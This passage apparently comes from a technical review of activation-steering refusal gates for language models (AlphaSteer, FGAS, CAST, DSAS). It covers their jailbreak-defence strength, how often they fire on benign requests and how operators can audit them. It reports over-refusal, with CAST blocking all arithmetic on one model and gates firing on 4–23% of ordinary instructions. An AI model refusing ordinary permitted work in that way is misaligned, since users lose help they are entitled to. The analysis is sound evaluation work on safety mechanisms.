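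### Inputs that the gate leaves alone

An advantage of hard gates is that when the gate stays off, the model is exactly the unsteered model, whatever the steering strength. AlphaSteer doesn't guarantee this. Any part of a benign activation that survives the projection is multiplied by the steering strength α, so doubling α doubles the unwanted steering.

FGAS, for example, is selective enough that an operator can set its strength for the hardest attack to control with little effect on benign tasks. When Luo and colleagues raised the strength from 0 to 3 on Qwen3 8B, scores on the benign tests stayed nearly flat. One of the five attacks was under control at a strength of 0.5, while another needed at least 1.

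The guarantee doesn't cover how many inputs the gate leaves alone, and Luo and colleagues don't report firing rates, but the AlpacaEval scores imply a minimum. FGAS lowered the win rate by 4 to 4.5 points, or eight or nine of the 200 instructions. The models generated text without random sampling, so an instruction that did not set off the gate should have received the same answer as before. Since each false trigger can lose at most one win, the gate must have fired on at least about 4% of these instructions, unless the judge was inconsistent. That is a high rate for ordinary requests, especially since FGAS's benign examples came from Alpaca, a similar collection. By the same reasoning, CAST fired on at least 23% of the instructions on Phi-4-mini.

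Hard gates and AlphaSteer also tend to fail in different patterns. CAST's errors can block a whole subject, as they did with arithmetic on Gemma but not on Phi-4-mini. AlphaSteer's leak can slightly affect every subject, which may be how it lost ten points on MMLU while sparing 95% of the benign near-misses. An operator who tests the right subject will spot CAST's failure at once, while a small loss spread across many subjects is easier to overlook. However, CAST's failure leaves users with no answer at all on the blocked subject.

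### Reading the log

The other argument for gates is that people can inspect them. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that DSAS gives each token a single number, so people can see which tokens drove the steering. They consider AlphaSteer much harder to interpret, because its behaviour depends on the projection, the refusal vector and the regression together.

That is true of how AlphaSteer gets its weights, but the resulting push is no harder to log. It is always a multiple of r, so an operator can record q · h at each steered layer, as with DSAS. CAST makes one yes-or-no decision per prompt, so an operator can find its firing rate on a day's traffic by counting. AlphaSteer and DSAS make no such decision, so someone first has to choose how large a push counts as a firing. That choice reintroduces a threshold, but only for the audit.

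A log only partly explains why a gate fired. On the posts with marked toxic passages, ranking each post's tokens by DSAS's score gave an average precision of 0.40 to 0.47, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for a random ranking. The highest-scoring tokens would therefore help a reader see what set off the gate, but would often be misleading. A per-prompt log is less detailed. For Bosco and Srinivasan's detector, it would have recorded the firings on benign prompts in jailbreak templates without showing that the template caused them.
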